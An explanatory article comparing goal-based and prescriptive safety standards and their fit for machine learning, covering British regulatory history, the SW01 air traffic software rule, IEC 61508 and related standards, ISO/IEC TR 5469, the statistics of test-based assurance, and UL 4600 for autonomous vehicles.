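# Goal-based and prescriptive safety standards for machine learning

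## What separates a goal-based safety standard from a prescriptive one?

A safety standard sets out what a developer must do, or must show, before others can treat a product as safe. Engineers follow such standards when they build aircraft software, railway signals, oil platforms and medical devices, and standards bodies and governments have recently begun to write them for machine learning. Standards differ in how much they leave to the developer. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with the edge of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the cliff's owner to install a rail one metre high, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling over the edge, which could be done with a rail, a hedge, a warden or a path set further back.

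A prescriptive standard specifies the techniques, design features or steps a developer must use. A goal-based standard sets a safety goal and lets the developer choose how to meet it, but requires a justified argument that the goal has been met. Newcomers tend to overlook this argument. For example, if a standard requires a rail of a certain height at a cliff edge, an inspector can quickly check it with a tape measure. If the standard requires only that people be prevented from falling, the owner could plant a hedge instead, but would have to show why the hedge is enough, and someone competent would have to judge whether the reasons hold.

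The choice between a goal-based and a prescriptive standard is awkward for machine learning. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Nobody has yet found a technique for a prescriptive standard to require that experts agree is sufficient to make such a component safe.

### Hazards, safety cases and integrity levels

A hazard is a potential source of harm, which at the cliff is the drop. Residual risk is what remains after the owner has applied every safety measure, such as the risk that someone climbs the rail. Neither kind of standard eliminates residual risk, so both need a test for how much is acceptable. The usual British test is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the owner keeps adding measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the safety it adds.

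A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its claims are the statements that the developer wants others to accept. Its evidence is the material offered to support them, such as test results, inspection records or a mathematical proof. The safety argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

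The nuclear industry was producing safety cases in the 1950s. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the theory behind them to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. Two notations for diagramming arguments came out of that period: Claim Argument Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation.

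In Goal Structuring Notation, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones. A circle holds a solution, which is an item of evidence, and a box with rounded ends holds the context in which a goal applies. For the cliff, the top goal might be "walkers on the path are acceptably safe from falling", with the context "in daylight, April to October". The strategy might be to address each way of falling separately. One smaller goal would be that the barrier holds when somebody leans on it, with a load test as its solution. Another would be that the ground beneath the barrier stays in place, with a geologist's survey as its solution. A critic can look at the finished diagram and ask why it has no branch for children who climb. Claim Argument Evidence is a similar notation that uses the three elements in its name.

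The safety integrity level (SIL) belongs mostly to the prescriptive tradition. It is a grade, usually from 1 to 4, for how dependable a safety function must be. The grade determines which techniques apply in many standards, including IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software.

Whether a rule sets goals or prescribes methods is separate from whether it is a standard or a regulation. A regulation is legally binding, while a standard, published by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract makes it compulsory. A standard also gains force when a regulator accepts compliance with it as one way to meet a legal duty. Much of the thinking about goals came from regulators and later spread to voluntary standards.

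### What a rule can fix

Safety standards range from prescriptive to goal-based. Moving along that range, a rule-maker can specify the technique, the work process, a measurable outcome, or only the need for a convincing safety argument, and the inspector's job is different in each case.

| What the rule fixes | A rule for the cliff | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| The technique | Install a rail one metre high | The rail |
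| The process | Survey the edge every spring, log each weak point and have a second surveyor review the log | The records |
| A measured outcome | Keep falls below one per million visits | The counts of falls and visits |
| The argument | Show, with evidence, that walkers are acceptably safe | The reasoning and what supports it |

Process rules leave the design to the developer, who can follow every step and still end up with an unsafe product. Outcome rules avoid this problem by setting a measurable limit that an inspector can check and letting the owner decide how to meet it. They may well be the best rules available for frequent, minor harms, but they work poorly for rare disasters. Oil platforms explode so rarely that ten years without an explosion is little evidence that any one platform is safe, and a regulator could collect enough data only by waiting for people to die. For such hazards,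 someone has to assess the argument that the system is safe in advance.

Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, surveyed British and foreign practice for the UK government and found that regulators rarely adopt a purely goals-based or purely rules-based approach. They supplement goals with non-binding guidelines and "safe harbours", which are listed ways of complying that the regulator will accept, and they add exceptions to detailed rules. Decker prefers to describe a regime as closer to one approach or the other.

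British workplace law combines the two approaches. *Innovation in regulation* (2017), from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes that law as "primarily goal-setting, not prescriptive" and reports that the final layers of prescriptive legislation have gone. It also describes an exemption the Executive granted to the gas company SGN, which wanted to run a 12-month trial in Oban with gas whose Wobbe Index, a measure of the heat a gas delivers at a burner, fell outside the range fixed in regulations of 1996. So at least one numerical limit had survived inside the goal-setting regime, and a firm that wanted to depart from it had to apply for permission.

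Military aviation combines the two approaches in another way, giving developers a known route to compliance but still requiring them to make a safety argument. Under the UK Military Aviation Authority's airworthiness text (2015), developers could use DO-178C, a civil aviation software guideline, as an acceptable means of compliance if a documented and auditable safety case supported it.

### Why Britain turned towards goals

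By 1970 British workplace safety law had been growing for more than a century, usually through laws that responded to one accident or covered one trade. The government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review it. In *Safety and Health at Work*, Robens and colleagues (1972) counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments, and concluded that the most fundamental defect was "too much law". Three decades later, Penny and colleagues used this report and Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster to identify three faults in prescription.

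Prescriptive standards shift responsibility to the regulator. A firm that takes the required actions has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on the rules and those who wrote them. Robens's committee argued that prescription had led people to see safety as a matter of detailed rules from outside agencies, when the primary responsibility lay with those who create the risks and those who work with them. Decker recounts that a US presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident similarly concluded that the regulatory system had produced "rule-following automatons".

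Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience. The committee listed some of the events behind British legislation: the thalidomide tragedy led to new controls on drugs, the Aberfan disaster led to a law on mine tips, and a mill fire that killed eight people in Keighley led to changes in the fire provisions of the Factories Act. Penny and colleagues argue that for an industry that does new things, rules based on the past are at best inappropriate and at worst create new dangers.

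The remaining fault of prescriptive rules is that they are slow to change. A rule records the best practice at the time it was written, and may later stop a firm from adopting something better. In 1972 the rules for chemical works dated from 1922, and regulations from 1921 still covered a lead-making process that nobody used any more. Officials could not easily update the rules. *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022) highlights the committee's finding that a new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to promulgation, and in one case fifteen.

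The committee's best figures came from construction, where factory inspectors had watched 140 sites for six months. Only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents involved a clear breach of regulations, and the inspectors thought further regulations would not have helped with most of the others. This shows that detailed rules did not address many of the causes of accidents. It is weaker evidence that the rules were useless, because the count could not include accidents they had prevented. Under the system the committee wanted to replace, factory deaths had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, although better medicine and technology account for some of the fall.

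The committee also seems to have started with its mind partly made up. Ashton, drawing on Chris Sirrs's study of the background papers, reports that it took much of its diagnosis from the government department that sponsored it and quickly dismissed the trade unions' call for more inspectors and higher fines. The Trades Union Congress had opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care. The three faults still seem real enough, but the case for goals rested on reasoning and telling examples, and nobody had compared the two systems.

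Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974, but the offshore oil regime changed only after 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. The inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, sat for 13 months and made 106 recommendations. Vielvoye (1990), reporting for the oil industry's press, wrote that Cullen objected to the existing rules because they imposed solutions instead of setting objectives and lagged behind the technology. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes his first recommendation, that the operator of each installation should have to submit a safety case for it to the regulator. Cullen wanted to keep some detailed rules. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, told the House of Commons that new regulations should mainly set goals, but that some detailed prescription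 was still necessary (Hansard, 1990).

Regulations followed in 1992. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a safety case had to demonstrate that the operator had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that it had taken or would take measures to reduce the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. After November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters until the Executive had accepted its case. Researchers who interviewed managers at 21 companies for the evaluation found broad support for the idea. The managers' most common worry was that supporting regulations on fire and explosion, and the accompanying code of practice, would cause a drift back towards prescription. One manager thought these threatened to dilute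 the safety case.

### SW01, a goal-based rule for air traffic software

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule SW01 takes the approach that the offshore regulations applied to whole platforms and applies it to the software in ground-based air traffic systems. Penny and colleagues described SW01 while it was still a draft. Two of them worked for the Authority and two for Adelard, which had helped to write the rule. SW01 became mandatory in December 2002, according to the Authority's *Guidance on Reasoning that SW 01 does not apply to a Change* (2009).

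The draft's top-level goal was that the risks of deploying the software should be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Meeting that goal is not quite enough for the regulator, because a system can be safe without anyone being able to tell. The air traffic service provider therefore also had to make arguments and evidence available. The draft divided this duty into four assurance objectives, each of which rules out a particular kind of error.

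Configuration consistency means that all the evidence comes from a known version of the software and its data; otherwise the provider might test one build and install another. Requirements validity means that the software's safety requirements state what is necessary and sufficient for safety in the wider system, because a program can meet its specification exactly and still be dangerous. Requirements satisfaction means that the software meets those requirements. Requirements traceability means that an assessor can follow each requirement into the design and the code, and that the program's other functions do not harm safety.

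The Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019) contain a later version with five objectives, which makes freedom from interference by other software a separate objective. Its top-level goal is a tolerable level of risk and no longer refers to ALARP.

A safety requirement under SW01 describes behaviour. The provider has to consider seven attributes: function, timing, robustness, reliability, accuracy, use of resources, and tolerance of overload. If a requirement omits one, the provider must argue why it does not apply. The assessor can then ask, for example, what evidence shows that the controller's display updates within a given number of seconds.

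SW01 divides evidence into direct evidence, which bears on the claim itself, and backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is credible and soundly based. In the Civil Aviation Authority's example, the claim is that a set of test results applies to a known version of the source code. The direct evidence is that every file has a unique number under a configuration management system, the tool that tracks versions. The backing evidence is the tool's track record and an audit of those numbers.

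The provider assigns each safety requirement an assurance evidence level from 1 to 5, which determines how much evidence is enough, and the regulator reviews it. These levels resemble SILs, but Penny and colleagues warn against confusing the two. A SIL points a developer to suitable engineering practices, whereas an assurance evidence level indicates how rigorous a case the regulator needs before it can be confident. In the 2019 version, the provider first sets the level by the worst credible consequence of failing to meet the requirement, with level 5 for an accident and level 1 for no immediate effect on safety. The provider then lowers the level to account for defences elsewhere in the system. If a redundant channel independently meets the same requirement, the level drops by two, so a requirement whose failure could lead to an accident needs level 3 evidence.

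At level 1, a statement that the tests followed good practice and met their criteria is enough. At level 2, the provider must produce the criteria, the specification and the results, and at level 3 an independent department must assess the tests. The main argument for functional behaviour can come from testing at levels 1 and 2, but from level 3 upwards it should come from analysis of the design or code, supported by testing. At level 5, the provider should prove that the timing is correct.

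Penny and colleagues also wanted the level to reflect factors such as the novelty of the solution, the complexity of the requirement and the number of subcontractors. They could not find an acceptable way to write these into a regulation, and the 2019 tables use only severity and defences. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to use the scheme for machine learning, where novelty causes much of the difficulty.

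At the higher levels, the provider is also expected to supply a second argument, independent of the first, partly because any long argument may have gaps and partly because some kinds of evidence can support a claim only up to a limit. Penny and colleagues put the limit for testing at a mean time before failure of about 100,000 hours, and a short calculation shows why. If a program fails at a constant average rate, with a mean time *M* between failures, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*t*/*M*). The SW01 guidance sets the threshold at 95% confidence, so testers must run the program without failure until this chance drops to 5%, at *t* = *M* × ln 20, or about 3*M*. For a mean of 100,000 hours, that is some 300,000 hours of failure-free running, or about 34 years on a single machine. The second argument can come from a separate team or use a different form of evidence.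 It need not establish the whole claim, but it should not contradict the first argument.

Only the objectives in SW01 are mandatory. About 25 pages of guidance follow them, and a provider may propose another method with the regulator's agreement. The Civil Aviation Authority (2010) also published guidance for off-the-shelf equipment and treats compliance with it as one acceptable way to meet the objectives. In practice, however, a provider that wanted to use SW01 to comply fully with a 2008 European regulation on air traffic software had to make much of the guidance mandatory in its own processes.

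### The difficulties its authors foresaw

Penny and colleagues advocated goal-based standards, and two of them had a commercial interest in the approach because Adelard sold one of the drawing tools that the paper recommends. They still reported that some contractors for the UK Ministry of Defence, which had been using goal-based standards for several years, found it hard to construct reasonable arguments or produce convincing evidence. The paper doesn't give the number of contractors.

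Part of the trouble was that safety expertise was scarce, so contractors hired outside specialists who might know little about the sector's own hazards or how the product had been developed. Firms tended to make this worse by treating safety as a "bolt on" feature and calling in safety staff to justify a system after others had finished designing it. By then it was too late to choose a design because its safety was easier to argue for. Penny and colleagues regard being able to make that choice as one of the main benefits of starting early.

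Evidence was also often missing. An off-the-shelf component might come with little evidence that it was sound, or a firm might have logged its faults but not its hours of operation, so it could not calculate a failure rate. Contractors were also used to documenting how hard they had tried, whereas the new rules required evidence of how the product behaves. A certificate of compliance with a standard such as IEC 61508 still helped, but it was mostly evidence about process, so the provider had to add evidence from tests, analysis or field experience of the product itself.

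Penny and colleagues thought that a full change might take several years and suggested training, software tools, reusable arguments for common components, and worked examples shared between firms. They doubted that the examples would be easy to get, because many real safety cases are commercially confidential.

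## Why do established software safety techniques fall short for machine learning?

A developer who finds it hard to write a safety argument can usually follow a prescriptive standard instead. Ordinary software has several good ones, which engineers have used for decades to build brakes, aircraft and chemical plants. These standards help far less with a learned component because of how they select techniques and why engineers believe those techniques make software safer.

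### How the standards grade techniques

IEC 61508 deals with safety functions, which put equipment into a safe state or keep it there. A light barrier that stops a press when somebody reaches into it performs a safety function. The developer derives the function's SIL from how severe the harm could be and how probable it is, as *AI at work* (2021) describes. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains that the standard has tables of techniques for the steps of software development, and that a developer can reach the same SIL with different combinations of them. At each SIL, a table marks a technique as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended.

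ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, has similar tables. Its grades run from A to D, with D the most demanding, and depend on how severe the harm is, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could control it. DO-178C, the civil aviation guideline, grades objectives instead of techniques. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is at level A and must meet 71 objectives. Level D has 26, and level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none.

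All three documents discuss structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests have executed. Its strictest common form, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

| Standard | Every statement | Every branch | Modified condition/decision coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Highly recommended from SIL 2 | Highly recommended from SIL 3 | Highly recommended at SIL 4 |
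| ISO 26262 | Highly recommended at A and B | Highly recommended from B | Highly recommended at D |
| DO-178C | Required from level C up | Required from level B up | Required at level A |

The reasoning behind these grades starts from a difference in how hardware and software fail. Hardware fails partly at random, because components wear out, and engineers can measure how often. Software, which does not wear out, fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and it fails the same way whenever the same conditions arise. Engineers call these mistakes systematic faults. Because engineers cannot count the faults they have not found, the standards require work that prevents or exposes faults, and require more of it where a failure would do more harm.

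Each safety integrity level (SIL) has a numerical target for failures, but Adler and Klaes point out that engineers apply it only to random hardware faults. The standards have no metric for how effective a software technique must be. The assumption that careful work produces safe software therefore depends on the judgement of the experts who compiled the tables of techniques. An auditor can check every document the standard requires without finding an argument that together they show the software is safe. Adler and Klaes think this becomes a problem when the experts' assumptions no longer hold, such as the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple.

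### The "4+1" principles

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, researchers at the University of York, summarised what software safety standards have in common as "4+1" principles. Safety requirements must address how the software could contribute to hazards. Developers must preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into a design. The software must satisfy the requirements. Developers must identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software. The "+1" is that confidence in the other four principles being met must be proportionate to the risk.

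Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) find a gap for machine learning under each principle. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, contains much of the technical detail behind such gaps. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The first difficulty is specifying what the system must do. Engineers can state in a sentence what a light barrier must do, but to require a system to "detect all pedestrians", somebody has to define every form a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair, the example in TR 5469. Developers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write such rules down. Existing standards for person detection require a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a set tolerance, whatever technology produces it. A tester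 can check that, but it does not define which shapes are people. Adler and Klaes add that engineers can overlook a hazard altogether. If they forget that a certain kind of moving object crosses an open work yard, a mobile robot may follow its specification and still swerve the wrong way.

Preserving the intent of the requirements is harder still. In ordinary development, a reviewer can trace "stop before hitting a person" through smaller requirements into particular pieces of code. In machine learning, the training data and the loss function (the score that training is designed to minimise) replace the detailed specification, so the reviewer has no individual statements to trace. Developers can write requirements for the data instead. In one example in TR 5469, two people independently mark lane boundaries pixel by pixel, and a third person marks a random 10% of the images again. An inspector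 can confirm that they did this, but even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the need for better tools to specify data requirements as its first research gap.

Goal-based standards also face this difficulty. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock et al., 2025) describes a criticism of AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about learned components. An AMLAS argument splits a claim of sufficient safety into claims that the training data are good enough and that the trained model is correct enough. The criticism is that an assessor cannot judge these claims separately, because how good the data must be depends on how correct the model must be.

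### Full coverage from two images

The next principle is that the software must satisfy its requirements, and structural coverage is one of the main ways to check how thoroughly developers have tested this. Suppose a programmer writes a rule by hand that makes a vehicle brake if an obstacle is closer than 20 metres and the vehicle is moving faster than 5 km/h. Branch coverage requires at least two tests, one where the vehicle brakes and one where it doesn't. Modified condition/decision coverage requires three: near and fast, far and fast, and near and slow. Each test checks something the programmer intended. If some code never runs during testing, either the tests have missed a requirement or the code serves none, and the developer would want to know in either case.

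Suppose a neural network replaces the rule. It turns a camera image into a score, and the vehicle brakes if the score is above 0.5. The network's code is a short loop over the layers. In each layer, the program multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero. One image executes all of these lines. Even if the programmer wrote the replacement as a branch, one image would normally take both sides, because some totals are negative and others are not. Only the final comparison with 0.5 needs a second image, so two images, one scoring above the threshold and one below it, give full statement and branch coverage. Each decision contains only one condition, so the same two images also give full modified condition/decision coverage.

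With random numbers in place of the learned weights, two images could still give full coverage, although the vehicle would brake for no good reason. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, and particularly on which totals are negative for a given image. Each pattern of negative and positive totals gives a different formula for the score. A network with 100 such totals has up to 2^100 (about 10^30) patterns, and two images exercise at most two of them.

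According to TR 5469, coverage measures remain usable for the libraries that do the arithmetic and for the code that describes the model, but the input space can be difficult to cover adequately. In ordinary software, the structure of the code corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, which makes testing efficient. Most learned components lack this correspondence. Mathematical proof works for portions of the code but hardly ever for a whole application.

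### Hazards inside the model, and how much confidence is enough

Developers of ordinary safety software match each intolerable risk to one or more mitigations. They usually design the mitigations not to interfere with one another, so they can test each one separately. With machine learning, a developer who adds training images to reduce one risk, for example images of cyclists at dusk, cannot be certain how the images will affect the model, and they may weaken its handling of a different risk. Small changes to the input can also be hazardous. An attacker can completely change a network's output by adding a disturbance too faint for a person to notice, and TR 5469 warns that hardware faults or sensor noise could have a similar effect.

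The "plus one" principle requires more confidence where there is more risk, and SILs serve that purpose. Adler and Klaes found two obstacles to adding tables of machine learning techniques for each SIL to IEC 61508. First, the new techniques should be as effective as the existing ones at the same SIL, but nobody has stated how effective those are. Second, if the committee instead used the numerical targets for hardware, learned components would miss the stricter ones by a wide margin. A SIL 4 function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. In 2022, they put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers had applied many of the usual measures.

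This comparison is rough. A car's camera captures a pedestrian in many successive frames, so misclassifying one image does not necessarily make a safety function fail, although errors in successive frames tend to occur together. Models have also improved since 2022, but the shortfall was at least tenfold. In Gaulin's account of the National Academies' report, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania describes a "critical gap" between the performance of machine learning and what people would expect in a safety-critical system.

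### Why testing alone cannot fill the gap

If the inside of a model is so hard to examine, a developer might prefer to rely on testing alone to establish that the model is safe. The calculation behind SW01's limit on testing, in the previous section, shows how much testing that would take.

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in one unit of exposure, such as a kilometre or an hour. If failures are independent, the chance of completing *n* units without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pn*). As under SW01, the test must run until this chance falls to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence the testers want, because a system with a worse rate would then have been unlikely to get through. Solving for *n* gives:

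*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95% confidence this is about 3/*p*, the same factor of three as before.

For example, to show that its automated car has no more than one collision per 3.85 million km, a carmaker must drive about 11.5 million km without a collision. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 40 km/h day and night would take about four months, which is expensive but feasible. A common target for airliners is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines running continuously.

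The system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A car that averages exactly one collision per 3.85 million km has only a 5% chance of driving 11.5 million km without one. A car ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. If one collision occurs during the test, the total distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 18 million km.

These figures depend on several assumptions. Test conditions must match the conditions of use and occur in the same proportions, so a million kilometres on dry motorways reveal little about wet city streets. The safest way to ensure this match is to limit the operational design domain, the range of conditions the developer intends the system to handle, such as road type, weather and speed. Testers must also recognise every failure, and the failure rate must stay constant. An assessor who doubts any of these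 assumptions can give the results less weight, but must then judge how large the doubts are.

The failure rate can change even if nobody modifies the software. TR 5469 describes data drift, in which the inputs move away from those in the training data, perhaps because winter arrives or a technician fits a new sensor. It also describes concept drift, in which the correct output for the same input changes. For example, if a factory speeds up a machine, a distance that used to be safe for the operator may become too short.

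The formula also assumes that the system does not change during the test. Strictly, every software update creates a new system and resets the count to zero. Developers of ordinary software can often avoid starting again by showing that an update affects only one module. This is much harder for a learned component, because retraining can change weights throughout the network and unintentionally alter behaviour. If the carmaker in the example retrained its model every month, its 100 cars would never complete the test. To count kilometres from earlier versions, it would need to show convincingly that the new version is no more dangerous.

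Simulation makes test exposure cheaper and lets developers rehearse situations that would be too dangerous to stage. However, an error in the simulator, such as unrealistic headlight glare, can affect every simulated kilometre. Developers must therefore validate the simulator against physical tests, and the validation result is another claim that must be defended.

Airliner manufacturers have always supported a rate of one failure per billion hours both by testing the design and by examining it to explain why it should work. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to reduce how much anyone has to trust the learned component by guarding it with simpler parts that engineers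 understand.

### Sorting uses of AI by whether existing techniques apply

TR 5469 classifies AI systems, partly by how the AI is used, to determine how far a developer can rely on existing standards. At usage level A1, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety-related system. At A2, it works inside such a system without making automated decisions, for example by running diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 are divided similarly, but cover AI that developers use only as a tool while building the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, perhaps by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the developer has separated the two so well that the AI has no effect on the safety function, and existing standards are enough.

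For the other levels, the answer depends on the class of the technology.

| Class | Do existing safety standards apply? | What the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Follow them | A library that does a network's arithmetic |
| II | In part | Follow them as far as possible and add other methods | A camera network in an automated car |
| III | No | No known methods reduce the risk enough | A deep network for which nobody can identify suitable methods |

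A single product can contain parts from different classes. For the parts in Class I, the annex to TR 5469 reviews each row of the technique tables in IEC 61508 and marks most of the techniques as applicable to AI. Coding standards suit the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the models. A technique marked "applicable" can be carried out on AI software, but that is no evidence that it would expose the faults of a trained model. IEC 61508 also has an old row on using AI to correct faults, a practice it does not recommend above SIL 1. According to the annex, the committee is reviewing that row; there is a similar entry for railway software.

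Most of the practical interest is in Class II, and the requirements for entering it seem low. In the report's automotive example, a deep network interprets camera images, and the drafters put it in Class II because they could identify methods for each property they wanted. For specifying the data set, those methods are manual curation and active learning, in which an algorithm helps choose which examples people should label next. Both are sensible, but the example does not show how much either reduces the risk.

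The advice on test data is more demanding. Developers should check that every safety-relevant scenario in their hazard analysis has matching data, and that the test data include all reasonable variations of each risky situation. The data should also be numerous and diverse enough, and the model's answers should stay stable when the input varies in ways a person would consider unimportant. An assessor could use these checks to find gaps in a developer's evidence. The report doesn't specify how much data is enough, so developers have to work that out from the risk reduction they need and the complexity of the conditions.

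Developers can also design the system to depend less on the model. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three patterns from the draft report. A conventional back-up can take over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions, or a supervisor can restrict the model to actions already known to be safe. If neither is possible, several models can vote, preferably ones trained by different teams on different data.

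A back-up or supervisor works well if simple equipment can recognise the danger, as when a laser scanner stops a warehouse robot before it reaches an obstacle. It works less well if the system needs machine learning to recognise the danger. Adler and Klaes also note that simple protection, such as an emergency stop, reacts in the same way to many different situations, so a robot may often stop when it could safely have gone round the obstacle. Putting a person in charge may not help either. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know that the road is icy, wonders why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

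TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, has three parts, and the first is meant to contain requirements. Work on that part began in February 2025, according to the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, which describes it as a companion to existing functional safety standards. The second part gives guidance, according to the *Artificial intelligence* proposal page of BSI, the British standards body. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

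Wolny and colleagues note that the group that maintains IEC 61508 is responsible for both TR 5469 and the new series, and that neither considers safety cases. That is slightly too strong for TR 5469, which mentions an assurance case, a broader term for the same kind of structured argument, as one way to present the overall case for accepting a system. But it gives developers little help in writing one. Adler and Klaes warn that, in the meantime, manufacturers can hardly show that an AI-based safety function complies with a functional safety standard, which may keep some machines off the European market even if they would make work safer.

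### What "immature" means

A safety technique is immature if nobody has established its effect on real-world harm well enough for experts to accept its use as sufficient. A technique can be immature even if the technology it protects is in everyday use. Maturity also depends on the application, so engineers might accept a method for a warehouse robot that moves at walking pace but reject it for a car on a motorway.

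A technique can be old and useful but still immature. Cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train a model on part of the data and test it on the rest, is decades old and helps to reveal a model that has merely memorised its training examples. Nobody knows how many accidents it prevents, and the standards have never quantified the effect of branch coverage on accidents either. But experts accepted branch coverage after long experience with programs that people had written and could read, and they have no comparable experience with learned components.

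Defences against malicious inputs show why experts are cautious. MagNet detects manipulated inputs and tries to restore them to normal, and Defense-GAN uses a second network for a similar purpose. TR 5469 lists both as possible countermeasures but also cites work describing situations in which both failed. If a standard had required either one, a developer could have complied fully and still sold a product that was open to attack.

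## How does UL 4600 combine a safety argument with a checklist?

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, combines a goal-based requirement with a list of topics. A developer who adopts it must write a safety case for the vehicle but may choose the technology and methods. Most of the standard's 281 pages list topics for the safety case to address. A standards committee can list what a developer should consider even when it cannot name a technique that experts accept as sufficient.

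Work on UL 4600 began in April 2018, a month after a prototype Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Deborah Prince of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) approached Michael Wagner, chief executive of the safety firm Edge Case Research, about writing a standard after he gave a talk at a UL event. Philip Koopman, the firm's chief technology officer and an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, became the lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts from developers, insurers, universities, government and a consumer group approved the text, and UL published it on 1 April 2020. A second edition followed in March 2022 and a third, with changes for driverless trucks, in March 2023.

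### What the developer has to argue

Koopman told the magazine that "we're standardizing the safety case" rather than the product. The standard doesn't specify, for example, whether a car needs lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. UL also states that the standard sets no pass mark for performance and no acceptable level of risk.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises UL 4600's definitions. A vehicle is "safe" if its risk after mitigation is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk that the safety case determines. The developer therefore decides what "safe" means and then argues that the vehicle meets that definition. Under SW01, by contrast, the rule set the top-level goal. Nat Beuse, head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, gave his company's top-level claim as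 "our vehicles are sufficiently safe to be on public roads", and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "sufficiently safe".

UL 4600 is stricter than ISO 26262 about how developers count risk. Carmakers who follow ISO 26262 usually check that no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and the standard does not explicitly require them to calculate the total risk. UL 4600 judges acceptability for the vehicle as a whole and highly recommends adding the risks up. Suppose a car has 500 hazards, each expected to cause one death in ten billion kilometres. Each hazard might look negligible, but together they would cause a death every 20 million kilometres.

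The standard also covers more kinds of harm, including damage to property and the environment, and more of the system, including remote services such as route planning in the cloud. It does not cover the performance of human supervisors. For example, if a car wrongly tries to hand control to a passenger with three seconds' warning, the standard covers the attempted handover but not whether three seconds is long enough.

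### Prompt elements

Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement followed by a list of "prompt elements", topics for the developer to consider in meeting it. Koopman calls these "all the 'Did you think of that?' things". Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road.

UL 4600 grades each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Broadly, a developer must address every mandatory prompt and may leave out a required one only if it cannot apply to the vehicle, such as a prompt about lidar for a car that has none. The developer must give reasons for leaving out a highly recommended prompt, while recommended prompts are optional good practice.

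According to the scope text of the current edition (UL, 2023), a developer who declares a topic outside the operational design domain must argue that the exclusion itself does not create unacceptable risk. One of its examples is excluding snow. Unforecast snow may still fall during a journey, so the safety case has to explain what the car will do then. The developer might argue that the car can safely end its journey by stopping in its lane, and provide evidence that snow is so rare in the city where the car operates that occasional stops add little risk. An assessor can check that evidence against weather records and ask for a new argument if the company expands to a colder city.

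In another example, a developer can exclude unpaved roads without lane markings by leaving them off the car's map, but must still deal with paved roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing.

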